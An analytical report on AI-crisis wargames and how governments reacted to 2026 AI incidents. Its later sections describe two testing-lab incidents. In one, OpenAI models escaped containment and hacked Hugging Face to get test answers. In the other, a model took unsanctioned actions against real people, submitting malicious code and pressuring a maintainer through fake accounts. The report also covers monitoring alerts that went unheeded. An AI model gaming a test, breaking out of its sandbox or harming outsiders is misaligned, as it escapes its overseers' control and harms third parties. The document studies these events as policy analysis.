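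Riedl and Matlin (2026) argue in *Position* that language models make adjudication more dangerous, because what a model writes can determine both what a country attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. They identify five ways such games can fail. The two most important here are opaque adjudication, in which nobody can tell why a move succeeded, and role collapse, in which players who should differ become alike. The other three are escalation introduced by the umpire's rulings, decision laundering (roughly, using a simulation to give a decision more authority than it deserves), and a failure of strategic imagination.

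Suppose one model plays Washington, Beijing and the umpire. China offers data about an escaped AI, and the umpire rules that American intelligence considers the data a trick. Washington breaks off the talks. Someone reporting on the game would write that cooperation failed, but the umpire, not either player, decided that the offer was false. If the model also reasons in the same way for both governments, the two players and the umpire all share one view of China.

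Riedl and Matlin conclude that no wargame using language models should inform plans, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. They would use such games to find weaknesses in the AI systems that advise decision makers. Requiring a safety case is sensible for a ministry choosing a war plan, but it may be too strict for a designer who only wants a model to look for flaws in a briefing before people play the game. Panda and Reddie recommend using models this way.

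Human umpires, such as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, can have some of the same faults. A model's consistency is easier to test, because an analyst can submit the same move 100 times and count how often the model allows it. It is harder to tell whether a consistent ruling is also reasonable.

People can make their own rulings more open. *Thumb on the scale* describes a method in which everyone in the room privately estimates the chance that a move will work, then reveals that estimate at the same time as the others. In groups of fewer than about 20, the median decides. An AGI exercise could use this method when a player claims that the AI has persuaded a general to disobey orders. The median might be wrong, but everyone would see how much the group disagreed about what such an AI could do.

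### What carries over to AGI exercises

The best evidence from human players concerns the information they are given. A single handout about a hacking tool probably determined whether any players used nuclear weapons. Designers of AGI exercises give players far more information, including a culprit, a deadline and a list of options.

Evidence that objectives cause conflict comes mostly from machines, so it should carry less weight. It still suggests that RAND could easily check the effect of its list of options by running some sessions without it, since League and Dawson couldn't tell whether such a list affects escalation. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues more broadly that a game's starting story, roles and available choices can push it toward war. In its example, a game that begins with China fully mobilized and American forces out of position can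 only show China winning.

These experiments don't show how often officials would choose conflict, because language models and students are not officials. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that could mirror human decisions would capture how odd people are. In Schneider and colleagues' sample, 18 percent of the players were students or at entry level, and 27 percent had government experience. Students don't have to justify their decisions to Congress, as officials may. An experiment with such players can show that a design feature can change decisions, but the size of the change could be quite different among cabinet members.

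### The missing experiment

A better test for AGI exercises would use one crisis in every session. As in Robot Insurgency, AI agents that nobody controls attack infrastructure, and the players advise the President. The organizers would vary three features at random:

- **A rival state.** Half the groups read a paragraph about China's AI program and recent military movements. The others read a paragraph of the same length about the domestic economy.
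- **An AI player.** In half the groups, a person decides what the agents do, within written limits. In the others, the agents follow a script.
- **The timing of attribution.** Half the groups learn after 30 minutes that nobody controls the agents. The others learn after 90 minutes. In Robot Insurgency, everyone finds out halfway through.

These three choices make eight versions of the game. Each feature splits the groups in half, so the same sessions can test all three. The main outcome should be an action, such as whether a group takes a hard-to-reverse step against another state, like a strike or a large movement of forces. Groups would write down their orders, and raters who didn't know which version a group had played would classify the orders. A second outcome could be whether the group ever asked who had deployed the agents and what the agents had access to.

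The number of groups depends on how large an effect the organizers want to detect. Let p₁ be the share of groups that act against a state when the briefing doesn't mention one, and p₂ the share when it does. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, each half of the experiment needs about this many groups:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

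If the shares are 30 and 60 percent, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.09, or about 40. The table rounds the totals up so that all eight versions have the same number of groups.

| Share acting against a state, without and with a rival in the briefing | Groups in each half | Groups in total | Players, at six per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 40 | 80 | 480 |
| 30% and 50% | 92 | 184 | 1,104 |
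| 28% and 40% | 244 | 488 | 2,928 |

The last row uses the difference in nuclear alerts from Schneider and colleagues' first crisis, and shows why 115 teams were too few to establish it. Nobody knows which row best matches an AI crisis. Around 80 groups would be a reasonable start. With that many, organizers could detect only large effects, such as mentioning China changing the outcome in 30 groups out of 100, but a smaller effect would at least mean that the briefing does not decide the outcome by itself. They would need about four times as many groups to test whether one feature changes the effect of another by a similar amount, for example whether the paragraph about China matters less when someone plays the AI.

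Running 80 groups would be a lot of work, but feasible. At RAND's early pace of about one session a week, it would take about a year and a half. Schneider and colleagues found more than enough players for 80 groups of six, but senior officials would be harder to recruit. One option is to invite 24 officials to the same event, divide them at random into four rooms and give each room a different version. Because every event would include all four versions, a difference between Washington and Stanford wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the briefing.

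Replacing the groups with an online survey would save money but might give the wrong answer. *Evidence of the unthinkable* tested whether tailored nuclear capabilities make escalation more likely. Its survey suggested that they do, but the effect was smaller when people played a wargame.

If the same person plays the AI in all 40 of those games, the result may only reflect that person's unusual cunning or dullness. Eight people playing five games each would be better, and each should play against groups that have read about China and groups that haven't. All eight would also need the same written goals for the AI, since League and Dawson's models kept the peace until Red received an objective that ruled out compromise.

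## Whether players change their minds and governments change course

An official may enjoy an AGI exercise, learn some facts from it, come away with a different view of the danger, or act differently at work months later. These outcomes are easy to confuse because someone who found the exercise absorbing will probably also report having learned a lot. But a player can become far more frightened of AI without learning who can revoke a system's access, or can learn this and never be asked about it at work.

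RAND has not published measurements of any of the four. Its notetakers record what players discuss and ask for, and Shamir and colleagues report much the same about the European sessions. RAND still credits its simulations with helping people refine how they make decisions in a crisis. Girven calls the sessions "a growing empirical base for understanding the human side of AGI policy". That is a fair description of the evidence on how people talk in a simulated crisis, but the sessions don't show what players believe the following week.

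The AI Futures Project writes on the AI 2027 website that its game has informed its thinking and that many participants found it helpful too. The game has run more than 30 times with at least eight players each time, which makes at least 240 seats filled. The project could therefore collect 30 sincere, enthusiastic comments even if seven in eight players had learned nothing. Testimonials, including detailed ones like Adler's, can show that a game affected somebody and suggest what to ask the other players, but they can't show how many people changed or for how long.

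Organizers' own statements are even weaker evidence. After an exercise on AI threats to emergency services, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, circulated a statement that the discussions "should be a wake-up call for government officials". That may be right, but the statement includes no example of anyone who took the threat more seriously afterward.

### The missing evaluation of Intelligence Rising

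Intelligence Rising comes closer to having a real evaluation. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox had tested the game at more than 30 events by the time they published *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). Based on preliminary findings, the paper called role-play a promising way to train people to think about AI's effects. CSER says that players fill in surveys before and after the game and that papers on the results will appear "shortly". In 2024, an evaluation by Lara Mani and colleagues was still forthcoming.

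The team does not appear to have published the results since. Papers run late for many reasons, so the delay doesn't suggest that the results were disappointing. But without them, nobody outside the team can say how much the game changes players' beliefs.

So far, the evidence consists of facilitators' observations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that big changes in players' beliefs are possible, which was not obvious to them at the start. In their view, players became more willing to discuss drastic change from AI, humbler about planning, and more aware of how much depends on cybersecurity and computing power. They describe these as impressions from talking to players during and just after games. Such impressions can support the claim that big changes are possible, since one changed player is enough to justify it.

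The players were also unusual in that, in at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to. They had less to learn than a Treasury official would, and what they already knew didn't always affect what they did. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to delay, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Players may have been faithfully imitating companies they distrust. Still, it would be rash to assume that teaching officials about the danger will make them stop in real life when players who already knew about it didn't stop in a game.

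The best-documented change of mind is the facilitators' own. Over the years, they became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, and came to see this as far better than a global catastrophe. They had moved away from treating AI as a contest between states, but by then each of them had run at least 15 games. ChatGPT was also released during those years, so the games may not be the only cause.

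### An hour at Harvard

The closest published substitute for a before-and-after study of an AGI exercise is a survey of people who attended a talk. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

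The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the subject.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
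|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates. Afterward, people who knew less tended to give higher ones. Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares interpret the increase as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker who gave people a conclusion and no way to check it would have had the same effect. The experts, who were best able to check, did not move toward the speaker's view, but this is weak evidence because only two of the ten changed their answers.

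The study had no comparison group and no follow-up, and the speaker was one of its authors. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they had all kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been about four points instead of six.

Even so, it is good evidence that an hour of argument can change the views newcomers report that evening. A two-hour crisis exercise might well change officials' answers as much or more. If it did, the exercise would deserve more suspicion, because nobody in the room is there to argue against the premise, as Kestin was.

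### What to ask officials

Many officials may already be worried before they play. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarizes a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology conducted from April to July 2026. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 93 percent had worked on AI policy. More than half put the risk of a potentially catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable. This figure combines people who thought the risk was acceptable with people who thought it was too high, so it doesn't show how many were alarmed. But if they were asked whether loss of control is a serious concern, many of these people would have little room to change their answers. The Harvard survey's question about whether the risk should be a global priority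 had this problem, because 93 percent already agreed.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a more detailed model. AI experts rated nine statements, including that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, on a five-point scale before and after some reading. The statements came from objections that experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The ratings can show whether somebody takes the subject seriously, but not whether they understand how control could fail.

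A better test for officials would include questions with right answers, such as whether a company can recall a model after people have downloaded it, or whether closing one of the five data centers running a model stops it. The organizers could also give players half a page about software that is behaving strangely and ask what they would want to know first. Raters could count how many players asked who deployed it and what it could access. This exercise would take ten minutes and would work equally well six months later with a different incident.

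Researchers have adapted games to collect data before. RAi UK, a British program on responsible AI, did so with a large role-playing game and ran the same scenarios in Britain and Australia, though these scenarios dealt with problems such as misinformation and fairness. RAND had plenty of players to ask, since its first 52 sessions filled about 700 seats, nearly eight times the Harvard sample.

### A pandemic exercise that changed little

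A government can learn something true from a good exercise and still do almost nothing about it. In 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020) quotes The New York Times on the scenario, in which air travelers spread a respiratory virus from China. The predicted toll was 110 million sick Americans and 586,000 deaths. Officials from more than a dozen federal agencies took part, along with several states and hospitals, according to HuffPost.

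The players found that agencies couldn't tell who was in charge and that masks were in short supply. According to a New Yorker passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Year of the Plague’* (2021), officials briefed Congress but never made the findings public, and they had made no meaningful changes by the time COVID-19 arrived.

The government had very little time to act on the findings. The draft report was dated October 2019, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) puts the first warning to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at December 30. No government could build a mask industry in under three months, so we can't tell from this exercise alone whether its findings would eventually have led to reform. The longer record is worse, because Crimson Contagion followed 20 years of preparedness efforts, according to Think Global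 Health, and those efforts had been meant to fix many of the problems that appeared during COVID-19.

Part of the explanation may be who heard the results. Journalists wrote in a Times report carried by Pulse Uganda that the planning took place many layers down in the bureaucracy and that the White House and Congress never gave it enough attention. They were writing after the disaster, when it is easy to pick out the warnings that mattered. But the explanation is plausible, and it should worry anyone running AGI exercises mainly for analysts and junior staff, because a player who discovers that no shutdown plan exists still has to persuade someone with a budget to write one.

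It probably helps to decide beforehand how the results will be used. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, held a four-hour exercise for more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. The scenario was a security incident involving an AI system, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). SoS-VO's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that the session would help CISA develop a playbook for such incidents.

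CISA's playbook is the clearest published case of a government document linked to an AI exercise. CISA already planned to write it, though, so the exercise could have improved it without being the reason it exists. The playbook is a plan for AI security incidents and may be of little use if the AI itself is out of control.

### A smallpox exercise that may have changed too much

On June 22 and 23, 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base to play the National Security Council during a simulated covert smallpox attack. *Dark Winter* (Center for Health Security) describes three meetings spread over 14 days of the simulated crisis, with media representatives among the observers. *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2002) recounts that the players "watched helplessly" as the disease reached 16,000 people in 25 states.

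Former Senator Sam Nunn described the results at a House hearing that summer. According to StrategyPage's *Terrorism* (2001), the national stockpile of 12 million vaccine doses ran out in 12 days, and panic and violence killed more people than smallpox did. Anyone could count the doses and see that there were too few for the country. The deaths from panic happened only in the story, but they seem equally well established when both results are listed together before Congress.

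The United States later planned to offer smallpox vaccine to 10.5 million people in phases. Scientific American reported that the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and that Dark Winter was the gravest of the outbreak scenarios. The September 11 attacks, which came less than three months after the exercise, and the anthrax letters that soon followed could also have prompted the plan. A committee report published by the National Academies found that the government never made clear to public health workers why it had chosen smallpox as a main target or why vaccination was urgent. Without those reasons, nobody can work out how much the exercise contributed. A cautious reading is that Dark Winter made smallpox familiar to people who were soon trying to anticipate the next attack.

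The size of an imagined epidemic depends heavily on how many people each patient infects. If 100 people catch smallpox in an attack, the fourth round of infection brings 1,600 new cases if each patient infects two others, and a million if each infects ten. In an article on Dark Winter, Barrett traces the exercise's key assumptions to a single outbreak, in Yugoslavia in 1972. A Fox News commentary quotes CDC researchers who concluded that nobody could reliably show that patients infect more than two others on average. It also describes the last natural case of smallpox, in 1977, when 12 unvaccinated people had face-to-face contact with the patient and none became ill.

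Even so, an epidemic like the one in Dark Winter may still be possible. Scientific American pointed out that the virus might behave completely differently in modern cities where most people are unvaccinated. But the designers had to choose a number that nobody knew, and the players spent two days watching an epidemic that depended on it.

*Dark Winter*, the script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, also gave players a state to suspect. Its opening briefing covers a reopened Iraqi vaccine plant, reports of former Soviet bioweapons scientists working in Iraq and Iran, and Iraqi troops moving toward Kuwait. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of biological weapons in Iraq. There is no good evidence that *Dark Winter* influenced the decision to invade, but its players would have had good reason to remember Iraq as a likely source of smallpox.

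Crimson Contagion gave the more reliable warning, but Dark Winter seems to have had more influence. Dark Winter's players were well known, members of the media watched it, and a former senator presented it to Congress. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason not to treat an exercise's influence as proof that it taught the right lesson.

### How an AGI exercise could mislead

AGI exercises depend on more unknown numbers than Dark Winter did, such as how fast AI will improve and how quickly rogue agents could spread. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to conclude that real progress might be faster than they had expected. Real progress then turned out to be closer to the game's pace than the designers had thought likely. Players who believed the game therefore learned something true,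 but the designers didn't know it was true at the time, and the technique would have persuaded people just as well if AI had stalled.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players often resist the idea of a future in which one company becomes rich enough to control what happens to everyone else. They suggest this may be because players understand markets well, or because they have trouble imagining extremes. An evaluation that counted players' acceptance of this future as learning would assume the second explanation without evidence.

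People who never play can pick up a false lesson too. Intelligence Rising starts with an AI race, so it can't validate the fear of one, yet Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition in AI.

The most dangerous false lesson for officials may be that proof comes quickly. An official who got a definite answer within a week in Robot Insurgency might, in a real crisis, wait for proof that never comes.

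### What practitioners do about it

RAND's repeated runs help analysts distinguish a common reaction from the influence of one forceful former general, but they don't correct a mistake in the scenario. If Dark Winter had been run fifty times, for example, every run would have used the same transmission rate.

Varied scenarios are a better answer, and Girven expects RAND to combine the findings from its scenarios eventually. For now, though, the variety mostly benefits RAND's analysts. An official who can spare only two hours sees a single scenario and leaves with that picture of how AI goes wrong. RAND doesn't report how many players come back for another. It could at least send each player a page describing a scenario with the same opening and a different cause.

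Debriefing can help if it covers more than the players' performance. Smith and colleagues end a RAND session with a look back, but they take the scenario as given. Designers could add a discussion in which they list the facts they invented and players say which ones they don't believe. In Dark Winter, the designers could have used that discussion to show the epidemic again with a lower transmission rate. The Center for Health Security now warns visitors to its website that the model's inputs were fictional, but it is best to tell players this before they leave the room.

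Gruetzemacher and colleagues also want other teams to design and run AI games, including outside Europe and North America. This is probably the strongest safeguard on the list, because separate teams are less likely to build the same mistake into their rules. If their players reached similar conclusions, those conclusions would deserve more trust.

Girven defends RAND's exercises with the idea from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, that control fails without feedback. The exercises themselves need feedback too, and because RAND invited its players individually, it could write to them six months later to ask what they remember, what they now doubt and what they have done as a result.

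## How governments and analysts read real AI incidents in 2026

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company didn't know whose agent it was and reported the break-in to law enforcement. The company's position was much like that of the players in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, so readers can compare its response with theirs.

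### An intruder from a testing lab

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off to measure the most they could do. The models got out onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that they were pursuing the narrow goal of passing the test.

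Nobody tried to switch the models off in time, though the models did not resist attempts to do so. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the tests on June 27, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. After a second alert, on July 5, the company took a compromised service offline and made repairs. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the models were on the internet the next day. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

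Players in Robot Insurgency asked for shutdown switches. OpenAI could stop its tests at any time, but nobody there both saw the alerts and understood them. Somani and colleagues had found that government plans lacked an emergency threshold. OpenAI lacked one too, weeks before any official could have known there was a problem.

Finding the culprit took nine days from the start of the break-in, close to the week that passes in the exercise. But it was the developer that found the answer, by searching its own records, and then told the victim. A company that kept worse records, or had more to hide, could have left Hugging Face and the police guessing for much longer.

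Hugging Face had shut the agents out before it knew whose they were, which supports the players' case for no-regret measures. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) adds that Hugging Face countered the breach with a Chinese AI model running on its own machines. An American company used Chinese AI to defend itself against American AI, which complicates any division of AI into "ours" and "theirs".

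OpenAI and Hugging Face both named OpenAI's models as the cause of the breach and investigated it together. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised the collaboration and argued that no single company working in secret could solve AI safety.

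### How the incident became a lesson about China

CSIS's *Red Kraken* presents the break-in as one of two early signs of a new age of cyber strategy. The other is a speech by Xi Jinping, which CSIS dates to the following day and describes as casting Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. CSIS concludes from these two events that the United States needs to understand how to strengthen its cyberdefenses, and it describes an exercise held "to that end".

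Members of two House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, took part in the exercise on July 21. A bipartisan group played the US government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played China's. In the scenario, China quarantines Taiwan in the summer of 2027 and prepares to hack the transport networks that American forces need to mobilize. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, then attacked the software that connects shippers and carriers, and finally targeted the data that AI-enabled logistics systems rely on.

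OpenAI disclosed the incident on the day of the exercise. The disclosure can't have prompted the exercise, because a scenario and a specially trained opponent take more than a few hours to prepare. If CSIS has the dates right, Xi's speech came after the exercise. The connection between the three events comes from the write-up, though a reader could easily suppose that the incident led to the exercise.

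Part of the inference is sound. If a model can break into a company while trying to pass a test, a government can order a similar model to do it on purpose. OpenAI's technical report makes a similar point about attackers adopting groups of autonomous agents. But this reading is based only on the model's skill and leaves out that nobody at OpenAI wanted it to attack Hugging Face. CSIS recommends using AI agents to play Iran, Russia, North Korea or nonstate actors in future games. It does not suggest including a system that has escaped its owner, although the CSIS piece describes one in its first paragraph.

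Some of the lessons about Beijing may also come from the game's rules. Each side divided tokens among ten targets and won a target by having at least three more tokens there than its opponent. CSIS found that the attacker moved toward whatever the Americans had left underprotected. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the attacker sees the defenders' choices first, as CSIS's description of the first move suggests. Winning all ten targets would take 60 tokens, 30 to match the defenders and three more for each target. The five least defended targets would take at most half of that. An attacker with 30 tokens can therefore always win at least five targets, however the defenders spread theirs, without knowing anything about Chinese doctrine.

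CSIS says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but it reports no comparison with the choices of Chinese officers or of people who study them. Its practical advice is sounder. Tight limits on what AI agents may do, tested ways to restore an earlier version of a model, and procedures for working without computers would all help against a Chinese attack or an American model that attacked without being told to.

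### Who treated it as a failure of control

Other people in Washington concluded that the AI itself was the danger. Biddle writes in The Intercept that this and similar incidents led to a flurry of proposals, including a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and a call by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. The case for either measure doesn't depend on a foreign enemy. Both are only proposals, however, and a kill switch would have done little in July unless someone had decided to use it.

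Britain gave the clearest official response of this kind, after a similar accident in its government's own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge when it noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it.

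Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. If the overall figure of 8 percent covers the same tests, the other models overstepped in one of 79 runs. An official who heard only the overall figure would miss how much the rate depended on the model.

AISI ended the tests and made the incident public within days. Its first account was mainly about containment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI also listed as one possible cause that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

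In October, AISI (2026) examined the models' behavior as a second cause. It still held that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, but it also called the incident a failure of alignment, meaning that the model had not reliably acted as intended. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

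In Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), the law professor Deven Desai argues that AI agents don't go "rogue", and that headlines saying they do suggest the companies could have done little about it. He writes that nobody should be surprised when software without limits tries everything. AISI's missing instructions fit this explanation, and so does the question of access that officials ought to ask first. But a missing instruction doesn't fully explain why a model would attack people after saying it would harm them, and OpenAI's models got around limits that engineers had built. Desai is right that the companies are responsible, but writing clearer limits may not be enough.

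Officials in the European exercises wanted an independent testing body like AISI, but AISI's own testing caused an incident. The two best-documented incidents of the summer both began with a test that went wrong, whereas none of the exercises described so far begins that way.

In both cases, the most important cooperation was between the organization running the tests and others that could help explain what had happened. AISI and Anthropic published their October analyses together. Exercises that include only cabinet members could not easily show this cooperation, because a cabinet might not hear of the incident until it was over.

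### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes what may have been the most dangerous episode of the year, although no AI escaped. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

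Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had used AI to help produce it. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The account depends on anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's report, adds that the Pentagon did not respond to questions. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, used a chatbot that combined public information with classified intercepts, then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report.

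The second step may have done as much harm as the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that one ship in 1,000 carries such components, and the chatbot flags 95 percent of those ships but also 2 percent of innocent ones. A flagged ship then has less than a 5 percent chance of carrying the components. An officer who sees an ordinary report, and assumes such reports wrongly accuse only one innocent ship in 10,000, would put the chance at about 90 percent. The change of format can therefore turn a weak suspicion into grounds for boarding a ship.

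The United States responded militarily to a supposed Chinese threat, and CNN's sources mention no attempt to ask Beijing about the cargo. The whole confrontation came from a mistake in an American office. Viewing events as a contest between states probably made the mistake more believable, because an officer in wartime expects reports like one of a Chinese ship smuggling nuclear parts to an enemy. CNN also reports that officials want to adopt AI quickly in case the United States must fight China, but its account doesn't show that this pressure led the analyst to use a chatbot.

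In August, the head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned that malign actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A few months earlier, an analyst in his own command had been the source of false information. The Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) reported in June that Bradley had also urged care in the military's own use of AI.

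Biddle argues that the near-miss could have led to human extinction, and that it shows people frightened of rogue AI are watching the wrong danger. Extinction would have taken several more steps than CNN's sources describe, since two navies can clash without a nuclear war. But the episode does expose a gap in RAND's exercises, which never give players an intelligence briefing that is false because somebody trusted a chatbot. Players can question what the intelligence means, but they don't practice asking who wrote it and how.

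### What the governments wrote down

During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the agreement from each side.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which nearly match. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)", but this is only President Trump's preferred name for AI, so it isn't evidence that the agreement concerns AI smarter than people. The White House promised another exchange "by November", and the Chinese State Council "in November". The passages on AI don't define an incident or specify who would answer a call, how soon, or what they would have to reveal.

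The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

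On November 30, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

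| When | What | Who has put it on record |
|---|---|---|
| September | A US-China dialogue on AI | Both governments, in writing |
| September | A US-China channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's description |
| November | AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's description |
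| November | A compact on human control of AI | A British proposal |

Only the first two are commitments that both governments have published, and they are promises to talk. The rest could still matter, because an official's description of a private agreement may be accurate, and a leader who has spoken publicly about human control is easier to hold to that position. But each government can later say it meant something else, and there is no text to disprove it.

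The phrase "human control" also covers very different things. Bessent's version would not have prevented the near-miss, because humans were involved throughout. An analyst asked the questions, officers read the report, and people were about to board the ship. A rule about military decisions would not have applied to OpenAI's tests either. Burnham's call is the furthest from being binding, but it comes closest to loss of control in the exercises' sense, because it presents AI itself as the danger and other countries as partners.

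The incident channel would be most useful in a crisis like Robot Insurgency. It might not have helped much with the ship, because nobody in Washington knew until the last moment that AI was involved. Faster military communications would have suited that case better, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on those.

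The US and China can open an AI communication channel without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or what they will use the channel for. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said it must develop under human control.

### Why a match does not show influence

In 2025, Robot Insurgency's players proposed a back channel with China on rogue AI. A year later, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but the timing alone doesn't show that the exercise led to the agreement.

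There are simpler explanations. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, so diplomats didn't need a simulation to think of another. The July incidents had given both governments a new reason to want one, and they were already working on military crisis communications. A channel is also among the easiest things for rivals to agree on, because it doesn't commit either side to saying anything.

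An exercise that produces many recommendations is also likely to match some policy by chance. Suppose it produces 20, and a government that has never heard of it has an independent 10 percent chance of adopting each one within two years. The chance that it adopts at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Counting only the matches would make the exercise look impressive. A fair assessment also requires counting the recommendations that were not adopted and checking how many of the adopted ones were already under discussion.

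The British case is harder to dismiss because AISI, which is part of the British government, helped run the European exercises. Burnham's proposed compact also includes independent checks. But none of those exercises took place in Britain, and AISI's own incident in July gave the government a more direct reason to worry about testing and oversight.

Real evidence of influence could be a negotiator saying that the idea came from a session, a briefing paper citing the after-action report, or drafts showing that a proposal appeared just after the officials responsible for it had played. No such link has turned up between any AGI exercise and the September agreement, the November statements or Burnham's call. Legislators attended Red Kraken, which should make a link easier to find, but CSIS reports no vote, bill or budget decision that followed from it. CSIS supports several bills, at least one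 of which was introduced in June, before the game. The federal playbook for AI security incidents remains the clearest case of influence.

The exercises could have had an effect even though there is no record of one. Diplomats seldom explain where an idea came from, and RAND doesn't publish the names of everyone who plays. Someone who had taken part in Robot Insurgency could have remembered the back channel while helping to draft the September agreement, and that influence wouldn't appear in either government's text.
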